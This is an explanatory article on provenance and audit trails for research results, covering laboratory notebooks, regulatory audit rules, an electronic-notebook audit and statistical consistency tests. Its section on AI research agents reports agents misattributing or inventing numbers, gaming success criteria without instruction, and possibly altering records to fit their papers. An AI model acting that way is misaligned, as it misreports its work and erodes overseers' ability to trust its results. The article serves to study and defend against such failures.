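# Tracing every reported number to a recorded run: provenance and audit trails for research results

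## What it means to trace a reported number to a run

Papers in computational research report many numbers produced by programs, such as accuracies, error rates, running times and averages over several experiments. Tracing such a number means finding the particular execution of the program that produced it, along with the data the program read and the settings it used. Laboratory scientists have long kept notebooks for much the same purpose. In computational work, the experiment, its raw output and the paper are all files, so software can do a good part of the comparing if somebody kept the files and recorded which ones belong together.

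Readers of a finished paper usually cannot trace a reported number to the run that produced it, so they take it on trust. A figure of 87.3% looks the same whether it is the average of five experiments, the best of fifty, a value from the wrong row of a table, or a number an author made up.

### Runs, records and the number on the page

Suppose a team has a new method for training an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures. They report that it reaches 87.3% accuracy, against 87.0% for an older baseline method. Both figures come from a test set of 1,000 labelled pictures that the team should not have used in training. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, and the same method with another seed gives a slightly different classifier. The team trained with five seeds and got 86.1, 86.9, 87.2, 87.9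 and 88.4%. The mean is 87.3, and the standard deviation, which measures how far single results scatter around their mean, is about 0.89 points. A careful reader may doubt that a lead of 0.3 points means much when the results scatter this widely, but 87.3 is still the correct mean of the five results.

Each of the five trainings, together with its test, is a run: one execution of an experiment or analysis, with its code, settings, inputs and outputs. The documentation of MLflow, software with which machine-learning researchers record their experiments, has nearly the same definition, with a single launch of a training script as its example. The files that a run reads or writes are its artifacts, so the test set, the trained classifier and the table of results all count. (In MLflow the word covers output files only, but a wrong input does just as much damage.)

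The paper's headline figure, 87.3, came from a sixth run, a short script that averaged the results of the five training runs. If nobody kept that script, the figure has no recorded origin, even though all five training runs do. Anyone can redo this average by hand, but that would be impossible with several thousand results and an unwritten rule for excluding some of them.

A log is a record of a run that the software writes while the run is going on. It holds settings, times, error messages and results, such as a test accuracy of 0.872 for the third seed. (NIST, the US standards agency, uses the word more broadly, for a record of events in an organisation's systems and networks.) Because the log is written during the run, it is stronger evidence than a table that somebody fills in from memory a week later, even though that table may be correct.

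Provenance is the recorded history of a value or file. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), a guide to the web's standard format for such histories, describes it as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing", from which others can judge how far to trust it. The history of 87.3 would show roughly that a specific version of the averaging script read result files from five runs, and that those runs used a specific version of the training code, five known seeds and one test set.

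A file name can't reliably identify a file's contents in such a history, because someone can change the contents and keep the name. A hash is a short code that a program computes from the contents themselves. With the algorithms in NIST's Secure Hash Standard, any change to the contents will, with very high probability, produce a different hash. If the record includes the hash of the test set, anyone with a copy of the test set can check that it matches the one the team used. A matching hash doesn't show that the contents are true, since a file of invented accuracies can be hashed too.

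All of this ends at the result file, so the paper still needs a binding, which is a recorded link from a number in the text to the entry in a run's output that it reports. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) adds bindings to papers written by AI agents. After each number, the agent places an invisible tag that points to a few lines of code, which open the raw data and return the unrounded value. Whenever the number changes, a program reruns those lines and compares the result with what is on the page. In the example, the lines for 87.3 would open the five result files and average them. Nguyen and Bagci's motivating case is an accuracy of 81.8% that becomes 84.8% in the third round of revision, although nobody changed it on purpose and a table two pages later still has the true value. With a binding, the program would catch that error as soon as the number changed.

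### The chain behind a result

A reported result depends on a chain: the world or a dataset, the measurement, the log entry, the result file, the number in the text, the sentence around it, and the conclusion. Different kinds of errors occur between each link and the next.

Between the dataset and the measurement, the usual problem is that the test does not measure what the team thinks it does. The 1,000 pictures may be a poor sample of those the classifier will be used on, or some may have wrong labels. Some may also be in the training data, a form of data leakage that inflates the score. The scoring code may have a bug. All of this can happen without a crash, and the log will look normal.

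Next, the measurement has to get into the log. A programmer can easily log the accuracy on the training pictures as the test accuracy. A run that crashes halfway may leave no entry. People can also edit a log afterwards, or write one for a run that never took place.

Then a person or a script gathers log entries into a result file. At this step, a seed can get counted twice, or a file from an older version of the code can end up in the new table. Whoever assembles the table also chooses which runs to include.

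Moving numbers from a result file into the text regularly introduces errors, even though the step looks trivial. Nguyen and Bagci's team recomputed by hand a selection of the numbers that AI agents had written. They found a change of −3.05% reported as −3.0%, and a difference of 48 episodes out of 200 reported as "48 points" when it is 24 percentage points. Proofreaders miss errors like these because they are small and plausible.

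A statement can be false even when the number in it is correct, as it would be if the team wrote that the classifier reaches 87.3% "on every seed". *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from agent-written papers in which the text reports 400 training epochs (full passes through the training data) but the logs record 320, or the text reports ten seeds but the agent ran nine. Recomputing a value does not always catch such errors. In one of Nguyen and Bagci's cases, the agent's code correctly counted 14 data series, but the sentence was about distinct series, of which there were 12.

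Readers can judge the last step, from sentence to conclusion, more easily than the earlier ones, but errors still occur there. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by The AI Scientist, an early automated research system, whose stated aim was to reduce the computation needed for training without losing accuracy. Accuracy increased, but so did the computation, and the manuscript presented this result as improved training efficiency.

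Later steps in the chain can look correct even when an earlier one is broken. If test images leaked into training, the log entry, the table, the printed number and the sentence reporting it can all match, but they will all be misleading. A check is evidence only about the step it covers, so it helps to know which step that is.

### Fabricated, misattributed, selectively reported and invalid numbers

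The chain from a reported number to its run lets readers distinguish different kinds of wrong numbers, though people often call them all fabricated. The distinction matters because each kind needs a very different fix.

A fabricated number is one that no run or measurement ever produced. Suppose the team trained three of five seeds, ran out of time, and typed 87.9 and 88.4 into the result file for the other two. The average, the text and the sentence all follow correctly from that file, so only someone who checks the file against the logs will find that two of the five entries have none. A number can also be fabricated by accident, like the 84.8 in Nguyen and Bagci's example, which no run produced. A missing record doesn't prove that a number was fabricated, because an agent may have computed the value and never saved it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore label such numbers "not found".

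A misattributed number exists in the record, but the text reports it as something else. For example, the team might print 88.4 as the mean over five seeds when it is the result of the best seed, or print 87.0 as the new method's result when it is the baseline's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found both patterns in papers by AI agents. They also found a standard deviation reported as an error rate and a "multiplier" of 1.57 that matched only a log line recording a time of 1.57 seconds.

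Of the 53 unsupported numbers in a sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand, 47 were of this kind. The sample comes from a single benchmark, so the proportion may well differ elsewhere, but the result is a reason not to assume that every unsupported number was invented. The most obvious automatic test, searching the team's files for the number, also fails to catch this kind of error, because a search for 88.4 will find it.

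Selective reporting is harder to locate at a single step. Suppose the team ran twenty seeds and reported the best five as "five seeds". All five runs happened, each value matches its log, and the mean is correct. Somebody selected the runs while assembling the result file, but it is the conclusion that misleads, because readers assume they have been told about every run. The effect can be large compared with the differences being reported. If the team reported only the 88.4 run and didn't mention the other four, a lead of 0.3 points would become one of 1.4.

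An invalid number comes from a real run, and the team reports it faithfully and in full, but the measurement does not support the meaning the text gives it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test pictures were also in the new method's training data, and the classifier gets all of those right. If it averages 873 correct answers overall, it gets 773 of the 900 unseen pictures right, or 85.9%. If the baseline's 87.0% is not inflated by the same kind of overlap, the new method is probably worse than the old one. The error is in the first step, and the reported 87.3% can still be traced to its runs without a gap.

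A reported number is traceable if the record contains that value for the quantity the text describes. Fabricated and misattributed numbers fail this test. Selectively reported and invalid numbers can pass it, so a fully traceable paper can still be wrong. A number can also have more than one of these problems, as when a team reports only the best of twenty runs on a leaky test set.

### Why AI research agents make the matter pressing

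An AI research agent is a language model that can run programs and handle files, and that carries out some or all of a research project, from idea to written paper. Human researchers commit every error described above, but agents can produce papers in much greater volume. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a system that produced 166 papers in 417 hours, while 55 volunteer reviewers took about three weeks to review 140 of them. Rasheed and colleagues infer that once papers take little effort to generate, auditing them becomes the bottleneck.

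Audits are needed even when rules require numbers to trace to a log entry. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had agents write 135 papers under such rules, and 114 failed the integrity check. Outsiders often lack the material to do this kind of checking. Of the 24 research systems that Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined in *Autonomous Research Agents*, most came with public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

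Incentives make this worse, because developers need some way to tell whether an agent's papers are good, and reading a paper takes less work than checking the work behind it. *CycleResearcher* (2024) trained a paper-writing model against the scores of an automated reviewer. Because the model might simply learn that reviewer's preferences, *CycleResearcher* also rescored the papers with a separately trained reviewer, which gave nearly the same marks. This is some reassurance about the quirks of one reviewer, but much less about a weakness that both share, such as having no view of the experiments. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) likewise scored agent-written papers with a language model that followed the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

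Automated reviewers of this kind respond much more to presentation than to wrong numbers. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) found that changing only a paper's presentation raised its score by 1.21 points on average, far more than scores varied between repeated reviews of the same paper. Nguyen and Bagci planted five errors in each of 60 real papers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. An agent that keeps a revision only when its score goes up therefore has little reason to correct 84.8 back to 81.8.

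Nguyen and Bagci studied agents that revised their papers to get a better score from a reviewer. The agents added many new numbers, but only about 4% of a random sample were wrong, so reviewer pressure did not make them invent results wholesale, at least in this one setting. Even at that rate, a long results section would contain several errors, and nothing in the paper would show which numbers were wrong.

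Agents also tend to control both the reported number and the record behind it. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that designs the experiment, evaluates it and writes the report controls both the result and the evidence for it. They found that language models gamed the success criteria without being told to at a rate of 30.5% on open-ended research tasks. If a number in the paper didn't match the record, such an agent could change the record to agree with the paper. Nguyen and Bagci looked for agents doing this by rewriting the code behind a number so that it returned the wrong value given in the paper. They found no case, even when the agent had instructions to keep the headline results favourable. However, their check ran on a snapshot of the data from before the agent started work, so the agent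 had no chance to tamper with the data itself.

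## Laboratory notebooks and audit trails

A scientist or an AI agent with control of both a reported number and the record behind it can change the record to fit the paper. Long before computers, laboratories addressed this problem by asking people to record their work as they did it, in a form that made later changes visible. People could still correct a result, but they had to leave the old version readable.

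### What the rules of the paper notebook were for

Most of the traditional rules had a practical reason. In 2008, the National Cancer Institute's *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records* told researchers to use a bound notebook with numbered pages. The US Patent Office gave no credence to loose-leaf or spiral notebooks because their pages come out so easily. In a bound notebook, a missing page leaves a gap in the numbering, and a new page is hard to insert. Indiana University gives its researchers the same reason.

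Researchers kept laboratory notebooks in ink and could not erase mistakes. They struck through a wrong entry so that it stayed readable, and noted in the margin why it was wrong. They signed and dated every page. They left no page blank, because a blank page suggests that the entries may be out of order, and someone could later fill it with a backdated result.

A witness then signed and dated each page too. The witness had to know the field well enough to follow the work but have no part in it. Under the 2008 guide, the witness confirmed that the researcher had done the work on the page. In the National Cancer Institute's current version, the witness states only that they have "read and understood" it. The weaker statement is more realistic, since a colleague who reads a page days later can't know what happened at the bench. The signature is good evidence that the page existed by a certain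 date, but much poorer evidence that the experiment took place.

Dates mattered so much because they could determine who counted as the inventor for a patent. According to the 2008 guide, Daniel Drawbaugh invented the telephone before Alexander Graham Bell but lost out because Bell kept better records.

That guide also warned researchers not to rely on electronic records and told them to print anything important, paste it into the notebook and sign it. NIH's *Guidelines and Policies for the Conduct of Research* (2025) now require all records to be electronic in the laboratories of the US National Institutes of Health, which includes the cancer institute. Researchers who have to take notes on paper must digitise them as quickly as possible.

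An ordinary computer file lacks the binding, page numbers and ink that protect a paper notebook, and anyone with access can usually overwrite a value without leaving a trace. Software has to provide that protection instead. The current cancer institute guide recommends storage in which entries cannot be changed once written, time stamps, and automatic identification of each author.

### Good Laboratory Practice, ALCOA and Part 11

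Regulators made these habits legal duties in areas where public safety depends on the data. One of the first such rules was *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978), in the US Code of Federal Regulations. It covers the laboratory and animal studies that companies use to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a product is safe. People must record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink", and date and sign each entry. Anyone who changes an entry must leave the original readable, give a reason, and sign and date the change. The Code's rule for studies submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency still has nearly the same wording.

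The 1978 rule also covers data that instruments collect automatically. Technology Networks' *Audit Trail Requirements for a Digitalized Regulated Laboratory* calls this the earliest regulatory requirement for an audit trail in a computer system. An audit trail is a dated record of who created or changed what, and it keeps earlier entries instead of overwriting them.

Good Laboratory Practice also includes an early, manual form of number tracing. Each laboratory needs a quality assurance unit, separate from the people who run the study, to check that the results in the final report match the raw data, meaning the original notes, printouts and instrument records needed to reconstruct the report. The OECD (1998) has similar principles so that its members can accept each other's safety studies without repeating them. The check depends on how well the unit can find the right record for each number.

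For drug manufacturers, the FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) describes a good record as attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA), whether it is on paper or electronic.

| Principle | On paper | On a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The person making the entry signs or initials it | Each person has their own login |
| Legible | Clear writing in ink | A file that people can still open and read |
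| Contemporaneous | An entry made and dated during the work | An entry saved and time-stamped at once |
| Original | No scrap paper copied out later | The instrument's own file, or a true copy |
| Accurate | A second person reviews the entries | A second person reviews the data and the audit trail |

Under the rule about originals, a printed infrared spectrum can't replace the instrument's file, because a reviewer can't reprocess the printout and the printed part of the spectrum may not show a contaminant. The FDA's term "data integrity" includes completeness and accuracy, while the integrity of a log means only that its entries haven't changed since they were added.

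*Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), usually called 21 CFR Part 11, sets out the FDA's requirements for electronic audit trails. It applies to electronic records that the agency's regulations require. The computer must generate the trail and record the date and time of every entry or action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not "obscure previously recorded information". Companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the record it describes, and let the FDA inspect and copy it. Part 11 doesn't require the reason for a change, but Good Laboratory Practice does. A complete entry under both sets of rules would therefore include the old value, the new value, the person, the time and the reason.

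Chromatography shows why an audit trail should keep old values. The instrument separates a mixture into its components, and software calculates the amount of each from the area under its peak on a graph. An analyst can change the calculated amount without repeating the measurement by moving the baseline under the peak. The FDA therefore expects the trail to include the user's name, the time of the run, the settings used to calculate the area, and the details of and justification for any reprocessing. It compares reviewing such a trail to checking the cross-outs in a paper record. If an analyst reprocessed a failing sample four times until it passed, the reviewer should be able to see all four attempts.

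### An audit of 26 typed values

Most academic laboratories work outside these rules, and an electronic notebook doesn't automatically give them the same protection. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, audited APS ELN, a notebook that Penkov designed and uses in a laboratory that makes thin coatings. Over seven months in 2026, seven people and several language-model agents wrote to its database 7,710 times. The agents made about a quarter of these writes.

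Penkov and Shen traced six hand-recorded studies from the making of each sample to the final stored values. The notebook includes file readers, small programs that extract results from an instrument's raw files. Penkov and Shen used these to check each of the 26 typed values against the files attached to the same study. Of these values, 13 matched, 4 differed and 9 had no counterpart.

The nine values without a counterpart may still have been correct. For example, the reader for an instrument that measures surface height returned only the total height range, so a film thickness had nothing to match. Results varied by field, with 11 of 14 values matching in three X-ray optics studies but only 2 of 12 in the three other studies. With so few values from a single laboratory, these rates are weak evidence about other laboratories, but the reason for the mismatches could easily apply there too.

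The notebook arranged its records as a tree, with samples under the process that made them and measurements under the samples. Researchers attached files and entered values at the right places, so a reader could nearly always tell which sample a file or value belonged to. But a value had no field for the file it came from, so the link between them existed only in the researcher's memory.

In one study, a database entry gave a coating's thickness as 319.4 metres. In another entry, someone had entered a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but the file-reading software extracted 8.97 from the stored file. Somebody might have replaced the file, a newer version of the software might have calculated the result differently, or the researcher might have averaged a different selection of measurements. Nobody could tell from the database which explanation was correct, partly because 62% of its files had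 no hash.

Two further studies were recorded by AI agents, which wrote down the source file for every result they reported. The values that Penkov and Shen spot-checked were correct. However, the agents put the values and their sources in free text and left the results table empty, so a program could not easily check them.

### Storing the source with the value

Penkov and Shen then changed the notebook to record the source of each value. When a reader extracts a value, the notebook stores the file's identifier, the reader and its version, and the name of the extracted quantity. When a person types a value, the notebook marks it as manual. Values with no source record, including all the old ones, count as unknown.

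If somebody chose which part of the data to use, the notebook needs to record that choice as well as the file and the reader. To measure the height of a coating, for example, a researcher draws two rectangles on a map of the surface, one on the coating and one on the bare material beside it. In one of the studies, different placements gave heights from 230 to 770 nanometres. The notebook therefore stores the rectangles' coordinates with the file's hash. It likewise records which hardness measurements went into an average and which part of a friction test was used.

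Other values don't come from a single file. A coating's wear rate, for instance, depends on several measurements, so the server calculates it from values already in the notebook, using the formula

K = A / (2FN)

where A is the cross-sectional area of the worn track, F is the force pressing on the surface, and N is the number of back-and-forth cycles. In one test, three measurements of the area averaged 5.98 × 10⁻³ mm², the force was 9.81 newtons and there were 1,000 cycles, which gives a wear rate of 3.05 × 10⁻⁷ mm³ per newton-millimetre. The notebook stores the version of the formula, a link to each input, and the value each input had at the time.

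Finally, a program called the drift check reruns each reader on the files with the stored selection, recalculates each formula, and flags any value that has changed. It also flags changes to a file, a reader's version or an input. In the hardness example, it could have shown whether the file, the reader or the selection had changed.

The notebook can now flag a value whose stated uncertainty is far out of proportion to it, but this check would not have caught the coating recorded as 319.4 metres thick, because its uncertainty of 15.3 looks reasonable beside 319.4. Only a limit on plausible thicknesses would have caught the wrong unit.

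To test the new design, Penkov and Shen had AI agents record two new studies, with instructions to store only values that came from a reader or a formula. All 46 values passed the drift check, but this is fairly weak evidence because the check used the same readers that had extracted the values. A better test, a separate script that worked from the raw files without the readers, reproduced 44 of the values to within 0.23%. The other two, whose calculation depends on how the software divides the data, agreed to within 4% and 10%.

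The design works when users follow the instructions. Nobody has yet measured how well it works over months of routine use, when busy people may find it quicker to type a number by hand. Penkov owns the company that develops the notebook, so an independent test would be welcome. Penkov and Shen examined the documentation and code of five other notebooks and data platforms and found none that stored both the source file and the extractor version for each number. Software that captures provenance automatically during computational work can avoid much of the typing, but a laboratory's instruments don't all send their data to one program.

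### False entries and lost values

A record made at the time of the work can still be false. Alston & Bird (2018), a law firm, lists problems that the FDA has raised in warning letters since 2014. Some batch records, which document how a particular batch of a drug was made, listed activities that nobody had performed. People had also signed for reviews that someone else had done or that had never taken place. A false entry of this kind can have a name, a legible value and the right date, and its audit trail will look normal because nobody changed the entry afterwards.

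The same applies to the team in the earlier example that never trained its last seed and typed 88.4% into the result file. An audit trail would preserve the invented number, who typed it and when. A source record like Penkov and Shen's would be more useful, because it would mark 88.4 as a manually entered value with no source file. To hide this, the team would have to fabricate a result file too, which would take a person some effort but an agent that routinely writes files only seconds.

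An audit trail also has to stay switched on. Alston & Bird's list includes companies that had disabled theirs. According to ECA Academy's *GLP*, a summary of the OECD's newer guidance on data integrity, users must not be able to switch the trail off unless the trail records that they did.

APS ELN's own log has a different weakness. The software adds a permanent entry for every write, with the type of record, its identifier, the operation, the user's account and the time, but not the old value. If someone changed a typed hardness from 8.97 to 14.1, a reader could see who changed it and when, but not whether that person had fixed a typing error or made a disappointing result look better. A drug company could not rely on such a log, because Part 11 requires earlier information to stay visible. Chemotion, one of the platforms in Penkov and Shen's comparison, avoids the problem by keeping a full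 copy of the earlier version each time someone saves.

The new source records partly help with this. If someone edits a value that a reader extracted, the notebook marks it as manual and notes the original reader, so an investigator could probably recover the old number by running that reader on the file again. If a person typed both the old and the new number, the old one is lost. Cryptographic sealing would not recover it, since sealing protects only what the log contains.

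## Testing whether reported statistics are possible

Most readers never see the log, notebook or database behind a paper, but they can still check whether its numbers agree with each other, using only the paper and some arithmetic. A mean, a standard deviation and a test result are all calculated from the same data by fixed rules, and no data could produce some combinations of them. These checks can show that something in the paper is wrong, but they can't trace a number to its source.

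### Impossible averages

The simplest of these tests is GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Brown and Heathers proposed in *The GRIM test* (2016). It applies to averages of whole numbers. Suppose 28 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and a paper reports their mean as 3.47. The answers are whole numbers, so their total must be too. A total of 97 gives a mean that rounds to 3.46, and a total of 98 gives 3.50, so no set of 28 answers has a mean that rounds to 3.47.

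In general, if authors report the mean M of N whole numbers to D decimal places, the total S must satisfy

(M − 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) × N ≤ S < (M + 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) × N

In the example, S would have to lie between 97.02 and 97.30, and there is no whole number in that range.

The GRIM test gets weaker as N grows. With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings can occur, so the test would detect a random wrong mean about 72% of the time. With 100 answers or more, every ending can occur and the test is useless. If a paper contains several wrong means, the test is more likely to detect at least one. In a study of 75 people, a single random mean has a 75% chance of passing, but six have only a 17.8% chance of all passing.

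Accuracy in machine learning is also an average of whole numbers, because a classifier gets each picture either right (1) or wrong (0). On a test set of 500 pictures, 436 correct answers give 87.2% and 437 give 87.4%, so a single run can't give 87.3%. The mean of five runs can, since 2,182 correct answers out of 2,500 is 87.28%. If a paper gives 87.3% as the result of its best run, it contains a mistake somewhere. A second decimal would make the test stricter, because the mean of five such runs can be 87.28% or 87.32% but not 87.30%.

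GRIM can check percentages reported to one decimal only when there are fewer than 1,000 items. The team in the earlier example used 1,000 pictures, so any accuracy it reported to one decimal would pass. GRIM also misses many errors on small test sets. With 500 items, both the correct 81.8% and the mistaken 84.8% in Nguyen and Bagci's example would pass, because they match 409 and 424 correct answers.

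### Real errors and false alarms

Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. Only 71 had suitable data and small enough samples. Of these, 36 had at least one inconsistent mean, and 16 had substantial problems. Brown and Heathers requested the data for the 21 more serious cases. They received data or enough detail for a check in nine cases, and all nine articles contained a reporting error. Authors who share their data may be unusual, but the result is still good evidence that GRIM finds real mistakes.

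The causes were mostly mundane. In one article, a spreadsheet formula had selected the wrong cells, so the mean and standard deviation of one group were counted as data points in the next. Several others gave the wrong sample size, for example by counting participants who had been excluded from the analysis, so the means could still be correct. The same thing can easily happen in machine learning. If a program crashes on 10 of 500 pictures and the team scores the other 490, then 428 correct answers give an accuracy of 87.3%, which is correct even though the paper reports the wrong number of pictures.

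Sometimes the person who applies GRIM makes the mistake. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each attractiveness score as a single rating and found several impossible means. The experimenters replied that each score was the average of two or three ratings. Each mean was then based on two or three times as many whole numbers as the critic had assumed, which made some of the means possible. Brown and Heathers made the same mistake with one of their nine articles.

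Other false alarms come from rounding and from data that only look like whole numbers. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible but 3.40 is not, and some software drops the final zero. Programs also differ on whether to round an exact half up or to the nearest even digit, so Brown and Heathers accepted either. Age can look like a whole number but may be recorded in completed years or in fractions of a year. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* therefore recommends stating a failure conditionally: the mean is impossible if the answers were whole numbers and the sample size is correct.

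### Standard deviations and reconstructed answers

Standard deviations of whole numbers can also take only certain values. In *The GRIMMER test*, Anaya (2016) used a computer to list the possible variances (squared standard deviations) for each sample size. For five whole numbers, the variance can be 0.16 or 0.24 but no value in between, and the decimals repeat in a regular pattern as the variance grows. GRIMMER checks whether a reported value fits the pattern for its sample size and whether it is possible given the reported mean.

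Some algebra leads to much the same check. If s is the standard deviation with the usual divisor of N − 1, the sum of the squared answers is

Q = (N − 1)s² + S²/N

If every response is a whole number, the sum of the squared responses, Q, must also be a whole number. Q must be odd if the sum of the responses, S, is odd, and even if S is even, because squaring a whole number never changes whether it is odd or even. For example, if 28 people have a mean of 3.46, S is 97, so Q must be odd. Because the reported standard deviation, s, is rounded, each reported value allows a small range for Q.

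| Reported standard deviation | Range for Q | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 374.59 to 375.24 | Yes, Q can be 375 |
| 1.21 | 375.24 to 375.89 | No, the range has no whole number |
| 1.22 | 375.89 to 376.55 | No, 376 is even and S is odd |
| 1.23 | 376.55 to 377.22 | Yes, Q can be 377 |

According to Anaya, the test works best with small samples, small standard deviations and many decimal places.

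SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques) looks for a full set of answers that would give the reported statistics. It starts with answers that have the reported mean, then moves pairs of them closer together or further apart until the standard deviation matches too. For the 28 people, it could start with fifteen 3s and thirteen 4s, which add up to 97. Changing a 3 and a 4 into a 2 and a 5 keeps the total the same but spreads the answers out. After eight such changes there are eight 2s, seven 3s, five 4s and eight 5s, with a standard deviation of 1.20.

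These need not be the answers people gave. Two 1s, two 2s, eleven 3s, nine 4s, two 5s and two 6s have the same mean and standard deviation. SPRITE is more useful for showing what the data would have to look like, and it takes the limits of the scale into account. A standard deviation of 3.20 would pass GRIMMER here, but SPRITE would find no solution, because the most spread-out answers with this mean (sixteen 1s, one 4 and eleven 7s) have a standard deviation of only 2.95.

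### Recomputing p-values

Psychologists often report a test statistic, which measures how strongly the data depart from what they would expect if there were no effect. They report it with the degrees of freedom, which depend mainly on the sample size, and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so anyone can recompute it.

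A program called statcheck automatically searches an article for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association (APA), recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. It also allows for rounding. Suppose an article reports t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. The p-value recomputed from 2.0 is .055, which is above .05. But the unrounded statistic could be anywhere from 1.95 to 2.05, which allows p-values from .0613 down to .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

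In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals and found 258,105 p-values in 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had an inconsistency that moved a result across the .05 threshold and could have changed the conclusion. The share of articles with an inconsistency is high partly because each article contains many tests. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent, and for 1.4% the inconsistency crossed the threshold.

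Errors that crossed the significance threshold were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%). Some researchers may round p-values down on purpose, or they may check welcome results less carefully. Statcheck can also flag a correct p-value because the test statistic is wrong, for example if someone types F(2,56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03.

Statcheck also makes mistakes. Nuijten and colleagues compared it with a manual check of 49 articles. It extracted only 67.5% of the results found manually, mainly because it skips tables and results with extra numbers in the middle. It flagged 7.2% of the p-values it extracted, while the manual check had found errors in 4.3%. Part of the difference arose because statcheck counts "p = .000" as an error, since a p-value can't be exactly zero.

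Another part came from corrected p-values. Researchers who run many tests often raise their p-values to allow for chance results, and a corrected p-value no longer matches its test statistic. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) calls this an important flaw. Nuijten and colleagues had thought such corrections were rare, because only 0.3% of the articles contained the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction. *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) found that corrections were more common than that but did not explain the high overall error rate.

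In that evaluation, statcheck's sensitivity, the share of real errors it catches, was between 85.3% and 100%. However, Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, cites another critic, Schmidt, who calculated a sensitivity of 52% from the same evaluation. The figures probably differ because the two sides disagree on how to count errors in results that statcheck never read. Böschen tested statcheck on 187 short examples and found that it ignored a result if a semicolon replaced the comma before the p-value. It also mistook some other statistics for chi-square tests and flagged them as errors. An author who gets no warnings should therefore check how many results the program read.

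### Unlikely baseline tables

Randomised trials allow a different kind of test. Researchers assign patients to groups by chance and usually print a baseline table of each group's average age, weight and so on before treatment. Chance should leave some differences of a predictable size between the groups. In 2012, the British anaesthetist John Carlisle used this to show that one researcher's baseline tables were very unlikely to have come from random assignment, and an investigation led to 172 retractions.

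Suppose a trial has two groups of 50 patients with mean ages of 54.1 and 54.2 and a standard deviation of 10 years in each. The difference between the means should typically be about 10 × √(2/50) = 2 years. A difference of 0.1 or less would occur in about 4% of trials, so it means little on its own. But suppose five unrelated characteristics match just as closely. To combine them, Carlisle's method converts each probability into a z-score, its position on the standard bell curve, and calculates

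Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

where k is the number of characteristics. A probability of 4% has a z-score of −1.75, so Z is −3.91. The chance of such a close overall match is about 1 in 22,000. Carlisle's full method also simulates the effect of rounding and, for each characteristic, keeps the least extreme of two or three calculated p-values.

Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied the method to 568 trials from all fields of medicine. By chance, 10% should have had groups that were extremely similar or extremely different, but 26.2% did. Some authors had probably confused the standard deviation with the standard error, a smaller number that measures the uncertainty of the mean. After Klang and Olsson allowed for this, 20.6% of the trials were still extreme.

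More importantly, the method assumes that characteristics are unrelated. Taller patients tend to weigh more, so a single accident of assignment can easily make one group both taller and heavier, and the method counts this as two accidents. When Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.4 between all characteristics, the share of extreme trials fell to 17.1%. At 0.8 it was 9.2%, slightly below what chance predicts. A correlation of 0.8 between all baseline characteristics is unrealistic, so correlation probably explains much, but not all, of the excess.

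The kind of extreme that remains matters. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, which describes software for screening trials, notes that people who invent a trial often make the groups too similar, to get past reviewers. In Klang and Olsson's sample, the excess of very similar groups had already disappeared at a correlation of 0.4. Most of the remaining extremes were groups that differed too much, which can be caused by fabrication but also by a faulty method of assigning patients.

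Another way to deal with correlation is to compare a suspicious trial with authentic ones. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* compared baseline p-values with those from many authentic trials, rather than with the values theory predicts for unrelated characteristics.

### What a flag says about an author

When a reported statistic fails GRIM or GRIMMER, a reader can usually conclude that the paper contains an error or an incomplete description. Carlisle's method supports a weaker conclusion, because an unlikely table can still be real. *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017) applies the method to 5,087 published trials. The method flagged 43% of the trials that journals had since retracted, but also 15.2% of the others. The paper lists fraud, honest error, correlation, the method of assignment and poor methodology as possible causes. A much stricter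 threshold of 1 in 10,000 flagged only 1.6% of the unretracted trials but missed 89% of the retracted ones.

None of these tests can distinguish an invented number from a typing error. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a commentary on trials in spine journals, argues that only an investigation can establish the cause, and that readers shouldn't suggest fraud before there has been one. An earlier analysis found no sign of systematic fraud in these trials and concluded that readers could generally assume they were genuine, but the commentary considers that assumption unwise too.

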